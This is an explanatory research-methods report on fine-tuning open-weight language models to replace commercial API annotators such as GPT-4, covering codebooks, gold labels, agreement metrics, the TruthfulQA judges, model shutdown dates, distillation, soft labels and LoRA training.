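# Fine-tuned open-weight models as reproducible substitutes for commercial API annotators

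## What is an API annotator, and what can replace it?

An API annotator is a commercial language model that labels a study's data. The researcher has no copy of the model. A script sends each text through an application programming interface (API) to the company that runs the model, which returns a label. Researchers use models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 this way for work they used to give to student assistants or paid crowd-workers, such as sorting tweets by topic or news reports by the kind of event. Some then train their own model to replace the API annotator. They start from an open-weight model, whose parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone may download, store and run within the terms of its licence, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task.

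In this report, an annotator is the person or model that assigns labels. A judge is an annotator that scores, compares or classifies answers written by AI models. The original model is the commercial model whose labelling the researcher wants to replace, and the substitute is the open-weight model fine-tuned to do that labelling.

### From codebook to statistic

Suppose a sociologist has 50,000 Reddit posts about data centres and wants to know what share of them oppose building more. The first step is to write a codebook, which lists the permitted labels and gives rules for difficult cases. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) wrote one for this question in *The Infrastructure Divide*. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds went through a sample of posts together until they agreed on three rules. A post that voices concern about water, electricity, costs or health counts as against. A report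 that a town has rejected a data centre also counts as against, but statistics alone carry no stance. A post that mentions a benefit or pushes back against opponents counts as in favour. The rule about news reports is debatable, since someone who shares news of a rejection may not approve of it. Even an accurate annotator won't correct for this, because the rule is part of how the final percentage defines opposition.

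People then apply the codebook to a sample of the posts. Their labels, called gold labels, are the standard of correctness for all later steps. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) insist that researchers keep the gold-labelled items used for testing out of both the training data and the prompt examples. A model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is. These separate items form the held-out test set.

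Next the codebook becomes a prompt, the written instruction to the model. It usually has a system prompt with the task, definitions and rules, and a user prompt with the post. Leaving out the definitions can lead to scoring errors. In Fang and colleagues' worked example, a model scored students' study goals for specificity from 0 to 2, using a prompt that did not explain what the scores meant. The model matched the experts on three conversations out of ten and scored the other seven one point too high. Its written reason for one of those scores was that the goal was measurable and actionable, which is different from being specific.

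The script goes through the posts one by one. Each request contains the prompt, the post, the name of the model, a few settings and a key that identifies the account to bill. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a 100-word paragraph is about 120 to 150 tokens. To write its reply, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model picks the most probable token. The reply might still arrive as "against", as "Stance: against" or as a paragraph of argument. To prevent this, the researcher can send a schema, a description of the permitted format, which restricts the reply to one of the three labels. The script stores each label beside the post's identifier. After all 50,000 posts are labeled, the researcher counts the labels. If 15,500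 of them are "against", the researcher reports 31% opposition. Koyama and colleagues found the same share in their set of about 800 posts.

### What the API withholds and what the weights give

The researcher in this example sees the model's input and output. The parameters stay on the company's servers, and the company does not have to disclose how it trained the model. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) adds that providers may attach their own system prompts and guardrails, which the user cannot see, and may change these or the model without notice. The researcher sees even less of the process with reasoning models, which generate long reasoning text before they answer. OpenAI charges for the tokens in this text, but its API does not return it.

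OpenAI has also restricted some settings. According to its *Using GPT-6*, a request that involves any reasoning must leave out temperature and log probabilities. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it can in the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to candidate tokens. Without them, a researcher cannot tell a post that the model labelled "against" with a probability of 99% from one where "against" was only slightly more probable than another label. OpenAI also decides how long its models remain available, and it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

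Downloading a model's weights changes most of this. The researcher can archive the exact file, run it on a university machine, read the output probabilities and keep confidential texts on site. The researcher can also train the model further on any available labels. However, the file does not include the model's training data. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" for this reason, since Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are released without their training data.

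Researchers can use an open-weight model and still get few of these benefits if they rent access to it through an API. Hosting companies sell such access, and the guide by Fang and colleagues starts its readers on two of these services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a particular model) every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in the log probabilities. They flagged 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none affected the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. Hosts of open models accounted for most of the endpoints, so the count is weak evidence that they are less careful than OpenAI. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. But the results show that an unchanged model name on a hosted API does not guarantee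 a fixed annotator, which requires running the model file oneself.

### Three procedures under one name

People speak of replacing GPT-4 with an open model when they mean any of three procedures, and only distillation copies GPT-4.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, set out a typical sequence and ran it on 14 classification tasks from published social science. They compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on 250 texts and adjusted the prompt until the labels were as good as they could make them. GPT-4 then labelled another 1,000 texts, and they fine-tuned small models on those labels, such as BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. Finally, they tested the fine-tuned models on 1,000 more texts with human labels. The method is attractive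 because GPT-4 labels only a sample and the small model labels the rest. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that using GPT-4 alone would have cost nearly $9,000 for one published study, which coded 6.2 million tweets on four dimensions. But the student learns the task only from GPT-4's labels, including the wrong ones.

The best-known early substitute started from Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that the Vicuna Team (2023) made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Vicuna-13B was trained to chat rather than to label, and later in 2023 researchers fine-tuned it again to replace GPT-4 as a cheaper judge.

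Researchers can also fine-tune a model on labels from people instead of GPT-4. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues, 2024) used tweets that trained political science students had coded as for, against or neutral on repealing Section 230, an American law central to disputes over what platforms may remove. The tweets came from a random sample of 2,978 out of 2.6 million. The team then fine-tuned open models, including LLaMA-2, on between 50 and 1,000 of the students' stance labels. The resulting models do the same task as GPT-4 but imitate the students. Where the students and GPT-4 disagree, the models should match the students' labels, so low agreement with GPT-4 is not a fault.

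The remaining option is to prompt an open model without training it. Koyama and colleagues did this with their data-centre posts. They gave four open models the same prompt, which contained their three rules and six steps of reasoning, and compared each model's labels with those of the two reviewers on 300 posts. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, then labelled the whole collection. They used the human labels to choose and test the model, not to train it. Such a model also annotates without copying the API annotator, but it has not been fine-tuned for the task, so it is an alternative to the substitutes this report covers rather than one of them.

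That design has a small flaw that recurs in this kind of work. The study used the same 300 posts to choose DeepSeek and to measure its accuracy. Fang and colleagues explain that this overstates the winner's accuracy, because the best of several candidates on any finite sample is ahead partly by luck. The effect is probably slight with four candidates, and a separate test set would have removed it.

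Even in the two procedures that bypass GPT-4's labels, the open model's makers may have already trained it on text from commercial models, as Vicuna's did. The claim that it copies no other model therefore holds for the labels of the task at hand, but perhaps not for habits it learned in that earlier training.

### Four measures on one small table

Whether a substitute is good depends on what it is compared with. In an invented test set of 200 posts, 20 are in favour of data centres and 180 are not ("against" and "neutral" share one label to keep the table small). The original model and a substitute have each labelled all 200 posts.

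| Gold label | Original model's label | Substitute: in favour | Substitute: not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 11 | 3 |
| In favour | Not in favour | 1 | 5 |
| Not in favour | In favour | 6 | 4 |
| Not in favour | Not in favour | 2 | 168 |

*Accuracy* is the share of items to which an annotator gives the gold label. The substitute correctly labels 11 + 1 = 12 of the posts in favour and 4 + 168 = 172 of the others, so its accuracy is 184 out of 200, or 92%.

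*Teacher agreement* is the share of posts to which the substitute gives the same label as the original model, whether or not that label matches the gold label. Both models label 11 + 6 = 17 posts "in favour" and 5 + 168 = 173 "not in favour", so they agree on 190 out of 200, or 95%. The substitute mislabels 16 posts, and the original model mislabels 11 of those in the same way.

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). The substitute labels 20 posts "in favour" and is right about 12 of them, so its precision for that class is 12/20 = 0.60. There are 20 posts that are actually in favour, and it finds 12 of them, so its recall is also 0.60, as is its F1. For "not in favour", precision and recall are both 172/180, so F1 is 0.956. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.78, and the 20 posts in favour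 count as much towards it as the 180 others.

*Cohen's kappa* asks how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. With p<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

The gold labels and the substitute's labels each have 10% of posts in favour. Two annotators who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of posts. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa can be calculated for any pair of annotators, including two people. Koyama and colleagues treated the kappa of 0.786 between their reviewers as the practical ceiling for a model, which seems fair because the reviewers had written the rules themselves.

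Now add a third annotator, a line of code that labels every post "not in favour" without reading it.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Teacher agreement | Macro-F1 | Kappa with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | – | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Substitute | 92% | 95% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Always "not in favour" | 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The line of code is two percentage points less accurate than the model that replaces GPT-4, even though it never identifies a supporter. Accuracy counts every post equally, and nine in ten posts belong to the common class, so labeling every post with that class gives about 90% accuracy. Agreement with the teacher has the same weakness. Macro-F1 and kappa reveal the failure to identify supporters.

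Real data are often more lopsided than this. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, trained a classifier on a database of terrorist attacks in which bombings make up 36% of the labels in the test set, while hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults together make up 1.7%. A classifier that never used those three labels would miss fewer than 2% of the labels but be useless for studying hijackings. Meher warns that training tends to produce this behaviour unless the researcher intervenes, and so gave each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing. The choice between annotators can also depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or F1. Across Pangakis and Wolken's 14 tasks, BERT trained on 250 human labels had a median accuracy of 0.89 against GPT-4's 0.88, but a median F1 of 0.34 against 0.59.

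Macro-F1, however, depends heavily on very few items. Had the substitute found one more of the 20 supporters, its F1 for that class would have risen from 0.60 to 0.63, while its accuracy would have risen by half a percentage point. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the gold-labelled sample across the labels, which puts more rare items into the test. But accuracy and kappa on a balanced sample do not describe performance on the 50,000 posts unless the researcher weights the classes back to their true shares. For categorical labels, Fang and colleagues suggest reporting kappa together with the precision and recall of each class.

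## Why do researchers stop relying on a commercial model's labels?

Researchers stop using API annotators partly because of price, but also because the company can withdraw or change the model, the same request can return different labels, and some texts must not leave the institution. A model withdrawal affected TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models answer questions truthfully.

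### How TruthfulQA lost its judges

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. Models answer in their own words, so someone has to decide whether each answer is true. Lin and colleagues did this by hand, then fine-tuned two models to judge answers for later users of the benchmark. One judged truthfulness and the other informativeness, since "no comment" counts as truthful but is uninformative. Lin and colleagues made both judges by fine-tuning Curie, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, through OpenAI's API.

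Lin and colleagues trained the truthfulness judge on about 6,900 reference answers, which they wrote as examples of true and false replies, and about 15,500 model answers, which they labelled themselves. To test it, they left one family of models out of the training data and compared the judge's labels for that family with their own. They reported an accuracy of 90–96%, but results for individual models and prompts went as low as 80%, for a GPT-3 prompted to write long answers. The judge tended to mark long or qualified answers as false, and Lin and colleagues still regarded human evaluation as the gold standard.

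Lin and colleagues also released the training data, so other groups could make their own copies of the judge through the same API, as researchers did for *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Then OpenAI withdrew Curie. In February 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI, 2024) released two replacements built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B. The model card lists TruthfulQA as the training data and refers readers to a code repository for details. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) lists the truthfulness judge as trained on English data, its term for the labelled answers of Lin and colleagues. So the new judge seems to have learned from the same human labels as the old one, not from the old judge's outputs. Because those labels were public, AllenAI could train a replacement after OpenAI withdrew Curie.

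It is less clear whether the old and new judges give the same verdicts. Calvo Figueras and colleagues write that the Llama judge achieved similar results to the GPT-3 judge, but they give no figure, and AllenAI's card has no agreement rate either. Two judges with similar accuracy can still disagree on many answers. If each is right on 90% of them, they could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how much their errors overlap. At 80%, they would disagree on 163 of 817 answers. Since Curie was withdrawn, measuring agreement has required saved Curie verdicts.

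AllenAI had warned that the Llama judge might fail on anything but the original questions. Calvo Figueras and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 400 answers in each of five languages, and found a kappa of 0.71 in English but 0.20 in Basque. They then trained Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B on the same data plus machine translations, which gave a kappa of 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque.

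Other papers used different judges. *Rowen* (2024) fine-tuned babbage-002, another OpenAI model, on the original data. *LoFiT* (2024) prompted a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and *TruthFlow* (2025) also prompted GPT-4. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used DeepSeek-V3. A difference between two published TruthfulQA scores may therefore come from the judges. Meta's scores in *LLaMA* (2023), for example, came from judges trained through OpenAI's API. To compare a new model with LLaMA today, a researcher should generate LLaMA's answers again and score both models' answers with the same judge.

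Researchers can also do without a judge. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, released in January 2025, shows the model one correct and one incorrect answer and asks it to pick. A few lines of code can score the result, but the format no longer tests the answers a model writes itself.

### Shutdown dates

OpenAI has since retired other models that researchers used as annotators. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that a human annotator who leaves can be replaced by someone with the same training, but nobody outside the company can recover a retired commercial model. All four of the closed OpenAI models they tested in their study, which they updated in April 2026, will have reached their shutdown dates by mid-January 2027. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later updates.

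| Model | Used as an annotator by | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | Cheng and colleagues | 14 July 2025 |
| GPT-4, version of March 2023 | *LoFiT* | 26 March 2026 |
| babbage-002, fine-tuned | *Rowen* | 23 October 2026 |
| o3-mini | Cheng and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, version of August 2024 | Cheng and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Cheng and colleagues | 14 January 2027 |

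OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months, less time than many studies take to get from first labels to publication. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

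Researchers can still lose access to a model they fine-tuned through the API, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on. OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service that Lin and colleagues used. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers cannot train new models from 6 January 2027.

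### Running the same script twice

A script can also keep working while the model behind it changes. The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" is an alias that OpenAI can point to different versions. It first referred to the March 2023 version, and OpenAI scheduled a switch to the June version for 27 June 2023. By 2026, OpenAI listed it as a third version, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. A study that names its annotator only as "gpt-3.5-turbo" therefore doesn't identify which version produced its labels.

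Cloud companies that resell a model may replace it on their own timetable. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. Researchers can look up announced changes, but noticing an unannounced one takes constant monitoring like that of Chauvin and colleagues.

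Even an unchanged model can label the same post differently on a second call. Cheng and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 1, so each token was drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model has a 70% probability of labelling an ambiguous Reddit post "against" data centres. Two calls both return "against" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both return something else with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree on whether the post is "against" only 58% of the time.

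If 5,000 of the 50,000 posts are this ambiguous, and the model is 99% certain about the rest, a second run would change the labels of about 3,000 posts. Most of these changes would cancel out, so the share of posts labelled "against" would typically move by about 0.1 percentage points, or 55 posts. The changes hardly matter for a study that reports only the overall share, but they could matter for one that picks out individual posts or follows their authors over time.

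Setting the temperature to zero stops the model from choosing its output at random, but tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change the label when two options are almost equally likely. Researchers often can't set the temperature on OpenAI's newest models.

### Texts that have to stay in the institution

The law, a data agreement or a consent form may forbid researchers from sending patient records, police files or confidential interviews to a company's servers. Removing names does not always help, because a rare illness and the name of a small town can be enough to identify someone. Running a fine-tuned open-weight model on the institution's own computers avoids the transfer. However, fine-tuning that model on GPT-4's labels requires sending GPT-4 the training texts. If those are confidential too, the labels have to come from people or from a model that already runs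 on site.

### Preparing for the annotator's retirement

Cheng and colleagues ask how researchers can reproduce annotation results once the original model is unavailable, which they call robust reproducibility. They start by identifying where labelling errors come from, because otherwise a researcher who changes models cannot tell whether worse labels are due to the new model or to a vague codebook. They distinguish four sources of measurement error: the guidelines (the codebook), the human baseline (the gold labels), the prompt and the model.

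The human baseline matters because nobody observes the true label directly. Let T be the share of items that the model labels correctly, R the share on which it matches the human labels, and e the share that the people get wrong. With two possible labels, and people equally likely to err in either direction, Cheng and colleagues' formula becomes

R = (1 − 2e)T + e + J.

J measures how much more often the model and the people give the same label, right or wrong, than their separate accuracies would produce. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, J is zero and the agreement rate R is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 82%. If they err on exactly the same items, R is 100%, although the model still mislabels 10% of items. A model may therefore match human labels better because it has become more accurate or because it now shares more of the annotators' mistakes.

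Cheng and colleagues examined the four sources on text-classification tasks from management research, such as sorting business proposals and finding where customer-service dialogues break down. For six tasks, three research assistants applied a draft codebook, discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook until they agreed. With the revised codebooks, GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, rose by 0.1 to 0.5. Part of this gain is due to how the comparison was set up, because the assistants had made the gold labels under the revised rules.

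The research assistants who had developed a codebook agreed with one another more than three others did who had only received it. When they classified what customers wanted, for example, their average kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the other group. Cheng and colleagues call the second group crowd workers, but they were also research assistants, so the gap shows the value of developing the codebook together more than any difference between experts and crowd workers. Moving the codebook from the user prompt to the system prompt made no statistically significant difference.

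On some tasks, a researcher who switches to another model from the same company can get much worse labels. With the same codebook and prompt, kappa on dialogue breakdowns was 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.22 for its o3-mini, compared with 0.74 for the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

Cheng and colleagues propose choosing an open-weight backup before a commercial model is shut down. The researcher runs the original model and several open ones on the same gold-labelled items, then uses a logistic regression to test whether each open model's chance of giving the gold label differs from the original's. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, the open model counts as a backup. In the main tasks where a closed model did best, at least one open model passed this test. The models were prompted, without fine-tuning.

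This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Cheng and colleagues recommend samples of 100 to 200 documents. With 200 documents and two models that are each right about 80% of the time, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends roughly eight percentage points either way if their errors are unrelated, so a backup that is five points less accurate would often pass. On customers' intentions, an open model passed although the best kappa of any open model was 0.25, against 0.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the test compares accuracy, not kappa. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, and to accept a backup only if the whole interval stays within that limit. Even an equally accurate backup may be wrong about different items, as with the two TruthfulQA judges.

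### What pinned versions and saved labels can do

Some of these problems can be solved without a new model. A researcher can pin the version by requesting "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "gpt-4o", so that requests keep going to the same version until it shuts down. Labels published with the prompts and the model's raw replies remain usable after that. Stanford HELM (2024), a project that evaluates language models, has published this material for a run of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Its website still offers the requests, replies, settings and score for every item, so anyone can recalculate the results without access to the model. People who need outputs that nobody archived may not be able to get them. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum was looking for old outputs and logs from this same version of GPT-3.5.

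For a finished study, such an archive may be enough. Other researchers can recompute the 31% opposition to data centres from the saved labels, check a sample against the codebook, or run a different analysis. The archive also removes variation between calls, since everyone works with the same labels. If the posts are confidential, the researcher may still be able to publish the labels alone, but outsiders then cannot check them against the texts.

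But saved labels cover only the items the model has already seen. To add next year's posts, the sociologist needs an annotator that labels them the same way as the old ones. Otherwise, a change in the percentage could reflect the new annotator rather than a change in opinion. The sociologist also needs new labels if a reviewer asks for a slightly different codebook. TruthfulQA always needs new labels, because every new language model writes new answers. A researcher who has kept the texts and GPT-4's labels can still fine-tune an open model on them after GPT-4 is gone, and use saved labels left out of training to measure how closely it matches GPT-4.

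## How is an open model trained and tested as a substitute?

Most of the work comes before training. An open model trained on GPT-4's labels also learns GPT-4's errors, so the researcher first needs to settle the codebook, collect gold labels and check GPT-4's labels against them.

### Preparing the labels

Changing the codebook or the prompt after labelling the training data would put those labels out of date. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how much agreement with the gold labels their study needs, and then to divide the gold-labelled items into three parts: 10–20% for finding errors and rewriting the prompt, 40–60% for choosing among the finished prompts, and 20–30% for a single final test. In their example of students' study goals, an early prompt scored 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, and the final prompt scored 0.89. The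 items for choosing a prompt, often called the validation set, can be reused later to choose training settings and thresholds.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) worked with 13,451 tweets from security researchers, companies and news outlets. They wanted to find tweets that name a concrete threat, such as a particular piece of malware. Two experts independently labelled 2,000 tweets and disagreed on 103 (kappa 0.89). The team dropped those 103 and held out 400 of the rest as the test set. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than the real task, because models probably struggle with the tweets that divided the experts. A model that is right on 93% of the undisputed tweets and half of the disputed ones would have an accuracy of about 91% on all of them.

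The team then compared three possible teachers on 1,000 other tweets, 600 of them from two public datasets. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored an F1 of 0.844, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano 0.831 and GPT-4o-mini 0.776. Llama labelled the remaining 11,451 tweets, so this study did not replace a commercial model. If the original model misses the agreement target at this stage, copying it makes little sense, and the researcher can fine-tune on human labels instead.

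The training items should resemble the texts that the substitute will label later, and the simplest way to get them is random sampling. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sampled items at random until the teacher had used 5 million tokens, which produced between 6,567 and 12,765 labels for each of three tasks. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes active learning, in which the teacher labels only the items expected to improve the student most. This may find rare classes sooner, but the training set then no longer has the same class proportions as the real texts.

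A judge's training data needs to include answers from the kinds of models it will judge. *How2Everything* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 72,920 GPT-5 verdicts. These verdicts were about instructions written by several models, from the small Qwen2.5 7B to GPT-5 itself. A judge that compares two answers also needs training examples with the answers in both orders.

More teacher labels help only a little. Kurniawan and colleagues fine-tuned CTI-BERT, a small model for security texts, on 1,497 human labels and got an F1 of 0.954. The same number of Llama labels gave 0.924, and all 11,451 Llama labels gave 0.931. Asking the teacher several times about each item can also improve the labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) took three answers per text from DeepSeek-V3 and kept the majority label. A majority vote reduces the randomness between calls but doesn't correct errors that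 the teacher makes every time.

Before training, the researcher has to look for texts that are in both the training and the test data. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) found that 219 of the 1,964 test items in Aegis 2.0, a public dataset of requests to chatbots, were also in its training data, 34 of them with different labels. A script can find exact copies by putting every text into a standard form and computing a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. MinHash, a related method, finds near-copies by estimating how many short word sequences two texts share. It is usually better to delete the training copy than the test copy, so that the test set stays as it was sampled.

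### Choosing a base model and its output

Most base models are encoders or decoders. An encoder such as BERT uses the words on both sides of each token and represents the text as a list of numbers. A decoder, such as GPT or Llama, reads from left to right and predicts the next token. Alderete and colleagues compared an encoder and a decoder that each had 400 million parameters and had been pretrained on the same data. After fine-tuning on 29,095 requests labelled as safe or unsafe, the encoder reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall of the two classes) of 84.6% and the decoder 80.8%. But in *VRLLM* (2026), where the task was to classify table rows and the training set had a million examples, encoders did substantially worse than decoders. A researcher with the resources should try one of each on the validation set.

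The next choice is how the model gives its label. A *classification head* is a small new layer that computes a score for each label from the model's internal representation of the text, called the hidden state. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the data-centre posts, the head can return only one of three labels. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used a classification head only with open-weight models because it needs access to the hidden state.

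The model can also *generate the label* as text, as GPT-4 does. The researcher can then keep the original prompt, but has to restrict the reply to the permitted labels. For *VRLLM*, researchers also obtained a numerical score by reading the model's scores for the tokens "0" and "1" instead of the text it wrote.

A third option is to train the model to write *a reason after the label*. Because the label comes first, the reason cannot change it, and the researcher can stop the output after the label to save time. Alderete and colleagues tried all three outputs with their decoder and measured balanced accuracy. They trained some models with LoRA, a method explained below that needs fewer computing resources, and others by changing all the parameters.

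| Output of the decoder | LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| Generated label | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Generated label, then a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Using a head instead of generating the label made no clear difference. With LoRA, training on reasons added four points. Ministral 3 8B, an open model, received each request with its human label and wrote a one-sentence reason for the label.

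To find out why training on reasons helped, Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons. Accuracy was 78.2% with the same fixed sentence after every label, so longer training texts alone did not help. Accuracy was 81.1% with reasons taken from other requests that had the same label. The content of a reason therefore accounts for part of the gain. Another part may be due to the training settings, because the model trained on labels alone gained 1.7 points when they halved its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They did not test the lower rate on the model trained on reasons.

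A model trained only on labels may also become unable to explain them. In experiments for *TLRD* (2026), such models often gave no explanation when asked or produced malformed text, and their labels got worse when they did explain. A researcher who wants explanations therefore needs to include them in the training data. However, an explanation written after the label justifies it and may not describe how the model arrived at it. If only the accuracy gain matters, the final annotator can leave explanations out. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) describes a model that is trained to write explanations but gives its label through a classification head.

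### Hard and soft labels

During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. A *hard label* is a single answer, such as "against". The usual loss for hard labels is the cross-entropy,

L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log q(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>),

where N is the number of training items, x<sub>i</sub> is a text, y<sub>i</sub> its label in the training data and q the probability that the student gives to that label. If the student gives "against" a probability of 0.9, a post with that label adds 0.11 to the sum. At 0.1, it adds 2.30. For a generated label of several tokens, the loss adds up the same term for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt itself usually does not count towards the loss.

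A *soft label* contains the teacher's probabilities for all the labels. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log(p<sub>c</sub> / q<sub>c</sub>),

where c runs over the labels. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose GPT-4 gives a post 0.55 for "against", 0.40 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "in favour", and the student gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.56, a considerable penalty for being too certain. With the hard label "against", the loss would be only 0.11, and it would fall further if the student became more certain still. Soft labels therefore pass on which posts the teacher found ambiguous.

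Researchers can train the student on both gold labels and the teacher's output. The loss in *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy with the gold label, the cross-entropy with the teacher's label, and the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. In the KL term, a temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that less likely labels count for more. The teacher was an open classifier that gave scores for all 60 labels. A list of only the highest scores would not be enough, because setting the others to zero would train the student to treat those labels as impossible.

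Many commercial APIs no longer provide the probabilities needed for this. OpenAI withholds them when a request involves reasoning. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user reported losing access to them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted confidence scores for labels could get them with reasoning switched off, but not while also using a schema to restrict the reply.

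Such probabilities would mean less for a reasoning model anyway. The model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the label, so the label's probability may be close to 1 even if another run would have produced a different label. The researcher can instead send the same post several times and use the share of answers that give each label as a soft label. This is expensive and imprecise. If seven answers out of ten are "against", the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Most researchers who copy a current commercial model will therefore train on hard labels.

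### Training a small part of the model

Training all the parameters of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the software also has to store several numbers about how to adjust each parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation to avoid this. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W<sub>0</sub> as it is and adds a correction, the product of two much narrower matrices B and A:

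W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Only B and A change during training.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 parameters. With r = 8, a common choice that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the full matrix. Doubling the rank doubles this total. A classification head has no earlier values to keep, so researchers train all of it alongside B and A, as in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026).

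B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the researcher can add the correction to W<sub>0</sub>, and the model runs as fast as the original. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The correction file was 35 megabytes.

LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate. At rates taken from earlier research, Alderete and colleagues' encoder was two percentage points less accurate with LoRA than with all its parameters trained. They then tried six rates for each method on the validation set and retrained the encoder with the best ones, after which LoRA reached 84.4% and full training 84.1%. At five times the original rate, LoRA's accuracy on the validation set fell to 68%. A poor result with LoRA may therefore mean only that the researcher tried too few learning rates.

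The researcher also has to decide when to stop training. *Agent in a Bottle* held out 10% of the teacher's labels and kept the version of the student with the lowest loss on them. This method needs no extra gold labels, but it selects the version that best imitates the teacher, which may not be the most accurate one. *Agent in a Bottle* also trained each student three times, since results vary from run to run.

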